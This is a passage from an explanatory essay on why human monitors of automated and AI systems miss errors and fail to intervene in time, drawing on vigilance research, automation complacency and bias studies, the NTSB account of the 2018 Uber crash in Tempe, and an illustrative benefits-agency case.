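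Errors also come far less often at the agency than signals do in the laboratory. If she reviewed all 10,000 decisions over 20 working days, she would see one about every 50 seconds and a wrong one every two days. Parasuraman's rule for sensitivity loss applies to events that come at least every 2.5 seconds, so it would predict that she becomes stricter about what she calls an error without losing sensitivity. There is little evidence to test this prediction, because only four of the 138 conditions that See and colleagues analysed combined a slow pace with letters, numbers or other symbols.

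The evidence for a decline is even less clear with complex displays. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes experiments in which people watched between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline in detection, though they missed many signals throughout. In another experiment, people who monitored three displays began to decline from the first signal. According to the US Army's plan, detection in complex tasks often starts low and then changes little. A steady hit rate through the day would therefore not show that the official was doing well, since she might have been missing most errors from the start.

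Supervising an automated car is closer to the clock test, because the driver has to notice a hazard when it appears. Hemmerich and colleagues report that studies have consistently found that drivers of automated vehicles get worse at detecting critical events over time, even in realistic conditions. They are replying to Peter Hancock, who argues that experimenters largely create the decrement by forcing people to keep watch. The driving evidence suggests that it also occurs outside the classic laboratory tasks. Hancock's argument may apply to the workplace too, since employers also make people sit and watch.

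Driving studies are hard to compare with the older vigilance experiments. Cabrall, Happee and de Winter (2016), in *From Mackworth's clock to the open road*, reviewed 39 publications and checked each driving task for 18 features of the classic experiments, such as rare signals and a long session. On average, the tasks clearly had only 36% of these features, and the publications reported a signal rate for only 21% of the tasks. Most of the tasks took place in simulators. In Rann and Almor (2025), *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, participants combined a driving-based tracking task with a search for targets, and their performance declined within a session of about 12 minutes. The decline began at different times depending on the measure and on how quickly targets appeared, so a single figure for how long drivers can pay attention would be misleading.

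Aviation provides some evidence about people who supervise automation. In a simulated flight task, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) tested whether people would notice a single failure of an automated engine monitor during a half-hour session. People who also had flying tasks were more likely to notice a failure in the first ten minutes than in the last ten, but the timing made no difference for those who only watched the engine display. In a two-hour simulation of a highly automated air traffic control display, people took longer to notice changes as the session went on.

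Gouraud and colleagues cite an analysis of real flights in NASA's incident database, in which 77% of the cases of suspected over-reliance on automation involved a probable failure of vigilance. This suggests that inattention is common when automated flights go wrong, but it does not show that crews became less attentive as a flight went on. Uneventful flights also produce no incident reports for comparison.

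There is much less direct evidence on people who review AI output for hours. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), users of AI agents described checking the output less carefully over time. One examined the system's work at first, but said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Others checked less when they were short of time or thought little was at stake, and some noticed problems only when an output violated their expectations. In these self-reports, users attributed the change to confidence and workload. The interviews did not measure whether the same person caught fewer errors in the third hour than in the first.

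*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests tracking whether users disagree with an agent less often over time. The agency could easily do this from its existing records, but fewer holds late in the day could also mean that the model had made fewer mistakes. To rule that out, the agency would have to compare the share of the model's mistakes that the official catches early and late in her shifts.

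Its natural errors would be too few for that comparison. Suppose her hit rate fell from 84% in the first half of a shift to 74% in the second. The agency would need about 250 wrong decisions from each half to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop. At ten a month, collecting them would take more than four years, assuming somebody eventually finds the errors she missed.

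## How reliable automation reduces checking

An official can miss errors even when she isn't tired. If the model has been right for months, she may leave most files unopened because opening them has rarely revealed a mistake. Researchers call this automation complacency, which means checking an automated system less than its risks warrant and so missing its failures. It increases as people gain experience with a reliable system and as more work competes for their attention, and it can appear without a long period of monitoring.

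Even if she opens the file, she may still show automation bias, which means following the system's advice instead of looking for and weighing the evidence herself. She may do nothing because the model raised no alarm, or confirm a refusal because the model recommended it.

| Problem | What happens at the agency | What brings it on |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decrement | She takes in less of what she reads as the shift goes on | Time on watch |
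| Automation complacency | She leaves most files unopened | A steady record of good decisions, and other work to do |
| Automation bias | She opens the file, reads the model's reason for refusing, and looks no further | Advice that she sees before forming her own view |

All three can let the same wrong refusal through, but a rest break will do little for an official who is alert and has learned that checking is a waste of time.

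### Competing tasks and steady performance

The first experimental evidence came from Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Across two experiments, 40 people completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a PC. In the first experiment, participants did a tracking task and managed the aircraft's fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for system malfunctions. They had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed.

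For some participants, the routine caught the same share of malfunctions throughout, either 56% or 87.5%. For others, it switched between the two rates every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant rate caught about a third of the malfunctions that the routine missed, while those with the changing rate caught about four-fifths.

In the second experiment, monitoring was the only task. Participants caught the routine's failures very efficiently, and its reliability made no difference. So the failures were easy enough to see, and half an hour of monitoring alone did not make people miss them. People missed failures when they had another task to do and the routine's performance gave them no reason to check it.

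Some of the people in the constant-reliability condition had a routine that missed 44% of malfunctions, yet its steady record still seems to have reduced their checking. This should worry any organisation that finds a stable error rate reassuring. Later work, however, mostly links complacency to high reliability. In *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) describe an experiment in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the whole task by hand.

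Even the better routine in 1993 missed one malfunction in eight, whereas the benefits model gets one claim in 1,000 wrong. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) tested conditions closer to the agency's in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*. In two studies, participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring automated systems. Their monitoring got worse as the systems became more reliable, as the participants gained experience, and as the monitoring became more complex. Their trust rose with reliability. Bailey's earlier dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity* (2004), concluded that complexity and long experience may severely impair people's ability to spot unexpected states in a highly reliable system. An agency's longest-serving official may therefore not be its safest monitor.

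Merritt and colleagues cite eye-tracking research in which people who missed automation failures had looked less at the part of the screen that showed the automated process. Two groups of researchers tried to fix this by moving the automated task to the centre of the screen, but neither succeeded. This suggests that people didn't miss the failures simply because they were looking in the wrong place.

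Another experiment helps to separate complacency from mind wandering during a long watch. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2018), in *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, had 16 people supervise an autopilot as it steered an uncrewed aircraft around obstacles. On one day it chose the wrong side in 40% of cases, and on another in 7%. Participants trusted the more reliable version more. Every couple of minutes, they reported on a second screen what they had been thinking about. The share of reports unrelated to the task rose from 30% in the first ten minutes to 47% in the last ten, but it did not depend measurably on the autopilot's reliability. With only 16 people, the study could have missed a modest difference. Still, it fits the 1993 result, since participants had no other job besides supervising the autopilot.

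A simple learning process can produce complacency, so it need not reflect a flaw of character. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a computer simulation of a person working with automation, built from a network of simple units that learn from experience. The simulation reproduced complacency and theways variable reliability and task complexity influence it. Attitudes may still matter somewhat. In a survey of 475 people by Merritt and colleagues, respondents' views about monitoring automation predicted how often they said they would check it in imagined situations, though how they would act in practice is harder to know. Their views about using automation to lighten their workload did not predict their answers.

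### How success removes the evidence

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not overcome it. They thought training and instructions could not prevent automation bias, which affects teams as well as individuals. They treated complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of how people allocate attention.

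Their account also includes a feedback process. To see how it could work with the agency's numbers, suppose the official recognises every wrong decision in a file she reads in full. In January she reads 1,000 of the 10,000 files, which takes 83 hours, and finds one error. Meanwhile, claimants' letters pile up on her desk, and people complain about the delay.

In February she reads 500 files. There is a 61% chance that none of them contains an error, and if she finds none, reading fewer files will seem to have done no harm. By April she reads only 100 files and has a 90% chance of finding no errors. The agency still makes about ten wrong decisions a month, but nearly all of them are in files she never opens, and she can't tell a wrongful refusal from a correct one without opening the file.

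Then an update raises the model's errors from 10 a month to 50. If she were still reading 1,000 files, she would almost certainly see at least one error, and probably about five. With 100 files, there is a 61% chance that she sees none. The model would then seem no worse to her than before, and nothing would prompt her to read more files.

A reviewer who notices a failure can start checking more again, at least for a while. But the less she checks, the more she depends on someone else, such as a claimant who appeals, to find failures.

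### When checking less is sensible

Her decision to read fewer files might also have been right. In *Attention and Complacency*, published in 2000, the human-factors researchers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that a person with several things to watch should look less often at the ones that rarely go wrong. Even someone who does this perfectly will miss some failures that occur while she is looking at something else, so a missed failure doesn't prove complacency. To show complacency, researchers have to work out the best rate of checking and show that people checked less often than that. The aviation consultancy Aerossurance, on its page *Complacency*, quotes their warning that to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals".

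An agency can roughly calculate how much checking is worthwhile. If each file takes five minutes to read and one decision in 1,000 is wrong, reading every file takes about 83 hours for each error found. If the model improves to one error in 10,000, it takes about 833 hours. An agency willing to spend 200 hours to prevent a wrong decision should read every file in the first case, but only enough in the second to find out whether the error rate has changed. If the rate has risen to 50 in 10,000, an official would still need to read about 600 randomly chosen files in a month, or 50 hours' work, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error.

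The best rate of checking can fall a long way as a system improves, but it doesn't fall to zero unless someone else is measuring the errors. The best rate also depends on whose interests count. Each check takes the official's time, but a claimant is harmed by any error she misses, so reading 100 files might be the best policy for her even if it is a bad one for the agency.

Most of the classic evidence does not meet Moray and Inagaki's test. The 1993 experiment compared groups with each other but did not establish how often participants should have looked at the automated task. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* supplied such a standard for a similar flight simulation by assigning a penalty to each way of dividing attention. The best strategy in this model did not depend on how reliable the automation was. When the researchers applied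 the model to earlier data, they found that people using automation whose reliability was constant and high monitored less efficiently than they should have, but improved over time. Complacency from growing trust would have made them less efficient, so the researchers concluded that complacency did not explain the poor monitoring.

A 2008 study by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, *Misuse of automated decision aids*, comes closer to showing real complacency. Participants ran a simulated life-support system with software that diagnosed its faults. The researchers knew which readings a person would have to look at to confirm each diagnosis, and participants tended to look at too few. But the study judged them against full verification of every diagnosis, and Moray and Inagaki could fairly reply that this may take more effort than it is worth.

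There is good evidence that people check less when a system performs steadily and they have other work, but much less evidence that they check less than they should. This makes the problem harder for the person responsible for the system. If ten wrongful refusals a month are too many and the official is already dividing her time sensibly, telling her to be less complacent won't help. The agency would have to take other work away from her or make each check quicker.

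### An experiment with a coding agent

Programmers who use AI agents now face this choice many times a day. Interviewees in *Looks Fine to Me* described becoming "mindless" once an agent had proved itself. The paper also reports a controlled experiment in which 36 people who could program in Python each used a coding agent to write six short functions, in two rounds of three. In each round, one function was correct, one had a fault that made the supplied checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem, and one passed the checks but had a silent fault that broke one of the written requirements. In a billing task, for example, the code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them.

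Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The instructions told them that passing the checks did not guarantee that the code met every requirement. They nevertheless missed most of the silent faults:

| Stage reached on tasks with a silent fault | First round (36 tasks) | Second round (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Did something beyond running the supplied checks | 33 | 32 |
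| Examined a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the fault | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the fault | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed it, by any route | 10 | 18 |

Almost everyone checked something, but in 23 of the 71 tasks they only took generic steps, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In another five, the fault was visible in their own test output, but they didn't recognise it. The agency could also mistake superficial checks for adequate ones if it counted how many files its official opened, because the count would include refusals where the official checked only the spelling of the claimant's name and not the decision.

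On 34 of the 43 tasks where participants missed the fault, they still rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Someone who knowingly skips checks to save effort should be less sure of the result, so this confidence suggests that most participants were not making that choice. One participant did give a reasonable argument for checking less, saying that the tasks felt low-stakes and did not seem worth more effort.

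The second round went better, probably in part because participants had seen how their first three solutions turned out. One said the results made them suspect "a trap". Participants didn't check more often, but they found and recognised more of the faults when they did. The tasks they got right also took nearly twice as long, 10.8 minutes against 5.8.

The experiment hints that a single success can relax people again. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, and tasks varied widely in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for this, but they call it suggestive. Over the whole experiment, people did about as well on silent faults after a visible failure as before one (40% against 39%).

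These results are better evidence that people struggle to check an agent's work than that reliability makes them stop checking. Two-thirds of the agent's first attempts contained a fault, so it never built up the record of reliability that made the interviewees mindless. Python beginners fixed 17% of the silent faults and advanced programmers fixed 57%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Current agents fail less often on tasks this small, and a test of complacency would need an agent that made no mistakes for weeks before its first failure.

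### What people approve in practice

Usage records cover the long periods that experiments leave out. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) analysed how people used the company's coding agent, Claude Code. By default, the agent asks for permission before actions such as changing files or running commands, but users can let it proceed without asking. New users let it take every action without asking in about 20% of their sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had used it for around 750 sessions.

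Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, so their reduced checking may not be complacency. They stopped it partway through in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for people who had used it for around ten sessions. (A turn is the work the agent does after a user's message.) Anthropic attributes this to people moving from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. In the terms of the 2019 EU guidelines, they move from being in the loop to being on it.

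That is plausible, and users who had stopped paying attention altogether would be unlikely to interrupt more often. But an interruption can mean that the user caught a mistake, changed her mind or was tired of waiting. Experienced users also probably attempt harder tasks than beginners, and people who found the agent unreliable may have given up long before their 750th session. The figures do not measure what share of the agent's mistakes either group caught.

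An approval rate doesn't show how carefully people check. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of the permission requests they saw. Suppose that two requests in every 100 are harmful. A user who refuses seven has a 93% approval rate whether those seven include both harmful requests or neither. To tell a careful user from a careless one, a company would have to know which requests were harmful and how many of them each user approved.

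Other evidence suggests that careless approval is likely. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes "approval fatigue", in which users facing repeated requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. It also cites a study of experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The second assumption failed in the experiment with silent faults. It works well until the tests miss something, and a developer who relies on it may not notice.

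### Following wrong advice

Automation bias concerns what people do after an approval request has prompted them to look at something. Several experiments have measured it by giving people advice that the researchers knew was wrong.

Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, asked 193 people to choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions, with software recommending one. The software was reliable 65% of the time for some participants and 90% for others. People with the better software decided faster and more accurately overall, so their greater trust in it was mostly justified. Some participants also saw in detail how the software had calculated its scores. This detail stopped people from rejecting good advice from the poorer software, but it did not reduce their acceptance of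 bad advice from the better software. People who expect the advice to be right have less reason to read an explanation, and it can't help them if they don't read it. Participants accepted bad advice even though they learned after every mission whether the software had been correct. The agency's official would not get that feedback.

Clinicians, including very experienced ones, also follow wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every experience level chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%. This supports Parasuraman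 and Manzey's claim that experts are not immune, although expertise helped. The ten correct suggestions at the start may have been enough to establish trust.

A larger study from the same year, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, also measured how accurately clinicians diagnosed patients without advice. It gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. On their own, they made the right diagnosis 73% of the time. Advice from a systematically biased model lowered this by 11.3 percentage points, while advice from an ordinary model raised it by 2.9. Adding images that showed which parts of an X-ray had influenced the biased model made no significant difference. The clinicians had the patient's history, symptoms and test results, so bad advice led some of them away from diagnoses they would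 otherwise have made.

### Call workers who overrode wrong scores

People do not always follow a wrong score, however. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers receive reports of possible child abuse or neglect and decide which ones the county should investigate. Since 2016 they have also seen a risk score from 1 to 20, which a model calculates from county records. A technical fault gave the model wrong values for some of its inputs, so workers sometimes saw a score that was too high or too low. Researchers could later work out the correct scores, which let them test how workers had responded to the wrong ones.

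*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports that the call workers changed their decisions when the county introduced the tool, but were less likely to follow its recommendation when the score was wrong. This held even for the highest scores, where a worker needed a supervisor's approval to go against the tool.

This evidence is strong in one respect, because it comes from real decisions about families, made by workers who did not know that anyone would test them. It doesn't show that they caught most of the wrong scores or knew that a given score was wrong. They may just have found that the score did not fit the case.

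The study did not vary the conditions of the job, so it cannot establish why these workers resisted when many of the radiologists did not. The most likely reason is that they had their own evidence. A call worker knew what the caller had alleged and could look up the family's history, so a low score for a child with a serious reported injury would have looked odd. A radiologist in the mammography experiment had only the image that the AI had supposedly read, so to disagree she had to trust her own reading over the AI's. A risk score also leaves the worker to decide whether to investigate, whereas the suggested category for a mammogram was a complete answer that the radiologist could adopt. Finally, call workers had made these decisions before the tool was introduced and still had the skills to make them without it.

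The benefits official's position would be more like the call workers' if the agency gave her the claimants' documents and let her keep deciding some claims herself. She would still have to choose which of the 10,000 files to open.

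## From noticing an error to stopping it

Suppose the official sees that the income figure behind a refusal looks wrong. To help the claimant, the official still has to find out what happened, decide to overrule the model and enter the change, and the payment system has to process it before the claimant's rent is due. People who have lost touch with an automated system can fail at any of these points. According to Gouraud and colleagues, they may take longer to detect a failure or miss it altogether, and may struggle to decide whether to step in and what to do.

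### The time condition

An intervention has five steps. The monitor notices that something is wrong, understands what it is, decides to step in and acts, and then the action takes effect. If *T* is the time between the moment the error becomes visible and the moment it does harm, the intervention succeeds only if:

t(notice) + t(understand) + t(decide) + t(act) + t(take effect) < T

Because the times add up, being fast at one step helps little if another is slow. Gouraud and colleagues describe two air crashes in which the crews failed at different steps. The crew of an Eastern Airlines L-1011 were concentrating on a red warning light and did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged and the plane was slowly descending. Before a crash at Mont Sainte-Odile in France, the pilots had selected the wrong unit for their descent, which made it far steeper than they expected. The unit appeared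 on the selection button but not on the display, so the display did not help them understand the problem.

If a stop causes little disruption and is easy to undo, a monitor can save time by stopping the system first and finding out why afterwards. This is harder when a needless stop is itself dangerous, as sudden braking in traffic can be.

### Six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's automated driving system was controlling the car, a modified Volvo SUV, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the vehicle's data and from a camera that faced the operator. This timeline comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle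 Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other"; predicts that the object will stay still or travel along the next lane | Still looking down |
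| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, with the same two predictions in turn | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Detects an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer round it | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in its path, registers an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Still looking down |
| About 1 | Still suppressing braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Watching the road |
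| 0.02 | Disengages | Steers left |

The SUV hit the pedestrian at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later. The system had never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Each time its classification changed, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. Its designers had also not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond. The longer figure is measured from the first radar detection, when the SUV was still finishing a curve and even a careful driver might have been looking elsewhere. The SUV reached the straight road 3.9 seconds before impact. A full stop from 44 mph would have taken 2.1 seconds, which left just under two seconds for noticing, understanding, deciding and acting. This estimate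 somewhat understates the available time, because a braking car takes longer to reach the pedestrian.

The operator took about one second from looking up to turning the wheel. If she had been watching the road at 3.9 seconds and had taken the same second to start braking, she could have stopped with about 0.8 seconds to spare. But unlike an ordinary driver, someone supervising a self-driving car must also decide whether to take over. Uber expected its operators to do so only when a collision was imminent, so an attentive operator might have waited to see whether the SUV would slow down by itself, and a two-second wait would have left her too little time to stop.

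Uber had removed several safeguards that could have made up for a slow or distracted operator. The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The companies feared the two sets of radars would interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movement. Its factory system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly, but in a separate track test with a crash dummy, the standard car also either avoided the collision or slowed considerably.

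Uber added the one-second delay so that false alarms would not make the car brake violently. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if it could prevent a crash without exceeding its braking limit. Otherwise it would only sound an alert and slow down gradually, even though harder braking could have made the impact less severe. The design therefore depended on the operator in the most serious emergencies, but it gave her no signal when the delay began. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to act on it.

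Uber had also cut the number of people in each test vehicle from two to one. Until autumn 2017, one person watched the road and the other logged unusual events on a laptop. Uber merged the jobs after fitting a tablet that made logging easier, and the merger let it put more vehicles on the road. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, including General Motors' Cruise, used two people. The remaining operator had to look away from the road occasionally to use the tablet. Uber could have used the videos to check what its operators were doing, but supervisors rarely watched them. Supervisors had still caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule in the 11 months to February 2018. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos.

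The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes. The phone had been streaming a television show, and she had looked down for 34% of the time the SUV was moving. Her longest look away lasted 26.5 seconds, one lap before the crash and on the same stretch of road.

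The agency called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". That is plausible, since she had completed the route 73 times with the system driving. Moray and Inagaki's defence is that a sensible person looks less often at things that rarely go wrong, but this can hardly justify 26.5 seconds without looking at the road. Still, one crash can't show that the system's reliability caused her behaviour. She had placed the phone in the console before setting off, and may have intended to watch the show however well the car drove. Uber had good reason to guard against both possibilities after catching 18 other operators.

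### A correction that takes days

The benefits agency has days to correct a mistake, but its official can still run out of time. Suppose the model wrongly refuses a claim and the claimant's rent is due in three working days, or 21 working hours. The table compares two ways of organising the official's work, with illustrative times:

| Step | Payslips in another office, manager must approve | Payslips on screen, official can overrule |
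|---|---|---|
| Notice: the file waits three hours, then she reads it | 3 h 5 min | 3 h 5 min |
| Understand: she gets the payslips and compares them | 14 h | 15 min |
| Decide: she works out whether the claimant qualifies | 20 min | 20 min |
| Act: someone reverses the refusal | 7 h | 1 min |
| Take effect: the payment system processes the change | 7 h | 7 h |
| Total | 31 h 25 min | 10 h 41 min |

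The claimant misses the rent in the first arrangement and gets the money in time in the second, though the official reads equally fast in both. Halving the official's five minutes of reading would save two and a half minutes, whereas having the payslips on screen saves almost two working days.

Giving her the authority to overrule refusals, as some laws require, would not be enough. If the agency left the payslips in the other office, the correction would still take more than 24 working hours.

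These times also assume that she opens the file. At five minutes each, she can read 84 files in a seven-hour day, but the model decides 500, so she would never see about five in six wrongful refusals.

A penalty for delay can make her miss errors even in the better arrangement. After the first reading, following up one doubtful refusal takes her another 36 minutes, enough time to read seven other files. If her manager judges her by the number of files she closes, she has a reason to let doubtful refusals through. The agency could count follow-up time separately, so that investigating a doubt isn't mistaken for slow work.

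A hold button gives the reviewer more time to investigate a wrongful payment, because the money stays with the agency. It gives her no more time with a wrongful refusal of a new claim, because the claimant still has no money and the rent still falls due. To give her that time, the agency would have to pay the claimant provisionally, and it would sometimes pay people who turned out not to qualify.

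Human review can work when there is enough time for it. For example, in one case from the UK AI Security Institute's 2026 incident report on cyber testing, a human reviewer caught a malicious contribution.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In both cases, time and evidence help only if the person knows what to do. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained why people may not know, using the example of industrial plants where computers handled normal operation and operators took over when something went wrong. Designers automated the tasks they knew how to automate and left the rest to the operators. The operators therefore had to deal with the hardest situations, but no longer did the everyday work that would have prepared them.

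Physical skills fade without use, which affects several steps of an intervention. Experienced operators can bring a plant to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while beginners overcorrect and make the process swing back and forth. After a long period of monitoring, a former expert may perform like a beginner. She then has to work out whether an odd reading comes from the original fault or from her own clumsy correction, which takes more time. She also needs more skill than on an ordinary day, because she takes over only when something is wrong.

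Monitoring a plant instead of controlling it also weakens an operator's understanding, because people remember what they use often and learn how a plant behaves by controlling it and seeing the results. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A monitor who must suddenly take over has no such preparation. Automation can also leave her less time to act by compensating for a growing fault, which hides the trend until it is beyond control.

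Bainbridge went further and called monitoring "an impossible task" where a company had installed a computer because it made better decisions than people. If people's judgement isn't good enough to make the decisions, it is hard to see how they could tell which ones to accept. This problem is serious when the monitor has to repeat the computer's reasoning, but less so when she has separate evidence. The benefits official can see that the model has misread a payslip even if she couldn't outperform it over 10,000 claims.

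Bainbridge's recommendations depended on how quickly a failure developed. People could shut a process down by hand if it could safely run for several minutes while they worked out what was happening. Failures that developed within a few seconds needed a reliable automatic response. She concluded that engineers should not build a process if they couldn't provide that response and the consequences of failure were unacceptable. By that standard, Uber should have used an automatic brake for the job it gave its operator, but it had switched off the one that came with the car.

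She also worried about the next generation. The people monitoring the first automated plants still relied on skills they had learned by running the plants by hand, which their successors would never have a chance to do. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* raises the same concern, that people who use an AI agent while learning a task may never gain the knowledge they would need to intervene. At the benefits agency, the first officials to monitor the model would be former caseworkers, but officials hired five years later might never have decided a claim.

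### Evidence from experiments and clinics

A person may be unprepared to take over because she has not been following the situation or because she has lost the skill over months or years. Most experiments are too short for skills to fade, so they can test only whether people lose track of the situation.

The best-known summary is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. It tested what Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. The prediction is that more automation improves performance while the automation works and worsens it when the automation fails. They defend the meta-analysis against later criticism in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*.

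Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. The stages of a task ran from gathering and analysing information to choosing an action and carrying it out, and a system had a higher degree of automation if it did more of the work at a given stage or took on later stages. The researchers ranked the systems within each experiment and calculated the correlation, from −1 to 1, between that ranking and people's performance. The average correlation was 0.51 for routine performance (16 studies) and −0.34 for performance after the automation broke down and people had to do the task by hand (nine studies). People's awareness of the situation also tended to fall as automation increased (−0.29, 11 studies).

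The trade-off looked much steeper in six experiments comparing systems that only analysed information with systems that also selected an action, with correlations of 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. This would matter to the agency, whose model decides claims instead of just summarising them. However, only two of the six experiments seem to have measured performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 is weak evidence. The whole analysis also had to treat each result as either statistically significant or not, because few of the studies reported effect sizes. The participants were students in all but four of the 18 studies.

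Experts may cope better. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, had licensed crews carry out realistic procedures in a full nuclear power plant simulator. The crews' awareness of the situation rose with more automation, and their performance during failures did not get measurably worse. In their reply to another critic, Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that such data can predict how people will perform in a complex system, because its behaviour is essentially unpredictable.

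Wickens and colleagues object that the automation in the simulator never failed. It guided the crews through procedures, and the failure was a plant valve that did not close. Automation that is still working could easily help people deal with a broken valve. The study measured awareness by asking which readings were important, and an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Each condition also had only eight crews, and the crews' own ratings suggested they felt further out of the loop with more automation. These are good reasons not to treat the study as a refutation. But Wickens and colleagues accept that their meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex workplaces, and regard the question as open. The difficulty of taking over after automation fails is fairly well established for simple laboratory tasks but uncertain for professional crews.

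A study of colonoscopies offers some evidence about skills that fade over a longer period. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues examined four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot polyps. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can develop into cancer, in 28.4% of the 795 examinations before and 22.4% of the 648 after. If the two groups of patients were alike, doctors working without AI missed adenomas in about a fifth of the patients in whom they would previously have found one.

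The drop is larger than chance would easily explain, and it occurred among experienced doctors doing their normal work. But nobody randomly assigned doctors to use AI or avoid it, so something else that changed between the two periods may have caused it. The centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one, and busier doctors may find fewer adenomas. The study also covered only 19 doctors. Three months seems a short time for experts to lose a skill, so they may instead have searched less carefully because they were used to the AI pointing things out. Either explanation would concern the benefits agency, since its official might have to decide claims alone after the director switched the model off.

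### The moral crumple zone

When nobody stops an error in time, people often blame whoever was closest to it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Accounts of both accidents emphasised the operators' errors, although the control systems had given the operators confusing information.

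The Tempe case fits this description in part. Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for holding Uber criminally liable, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She had no control over the disabled brakes, the one-second delay or the decision to remove her colleague. But some of the blame was fairly hers, because she could have watched the road, and the NTSB's calculation suggests that she would then probably have had enough time to react.

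If she had instead been logging an event on the tablet, as her job sometimes required, and had looked up one second before impact, she would have had just as little time to react but would have broken no rule. If the public had still blamed her and ignored the design, she would have been a moral crumple zone in the full sense.

At the benefits agency, the official's name would be on every file she reviewed, including one where the claimant needed a correction within 21 working hours and it took 31. An alert, well-trained replacement would also have failed, because she too would have lacked what Sterz and colleagues call causal power. Disciplining the official would not help the next claimant. The managers who kept the payslips in another office and required a second signature could have prevented the harm, and they should answer for it. If the official had the payslips on screen, the authority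 to overrule the refusal and enough time to do so, but still let through a refusal she knew was wrong, she would have to answer for it herself.

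## Ways to keep monitoring effective, and how well they work

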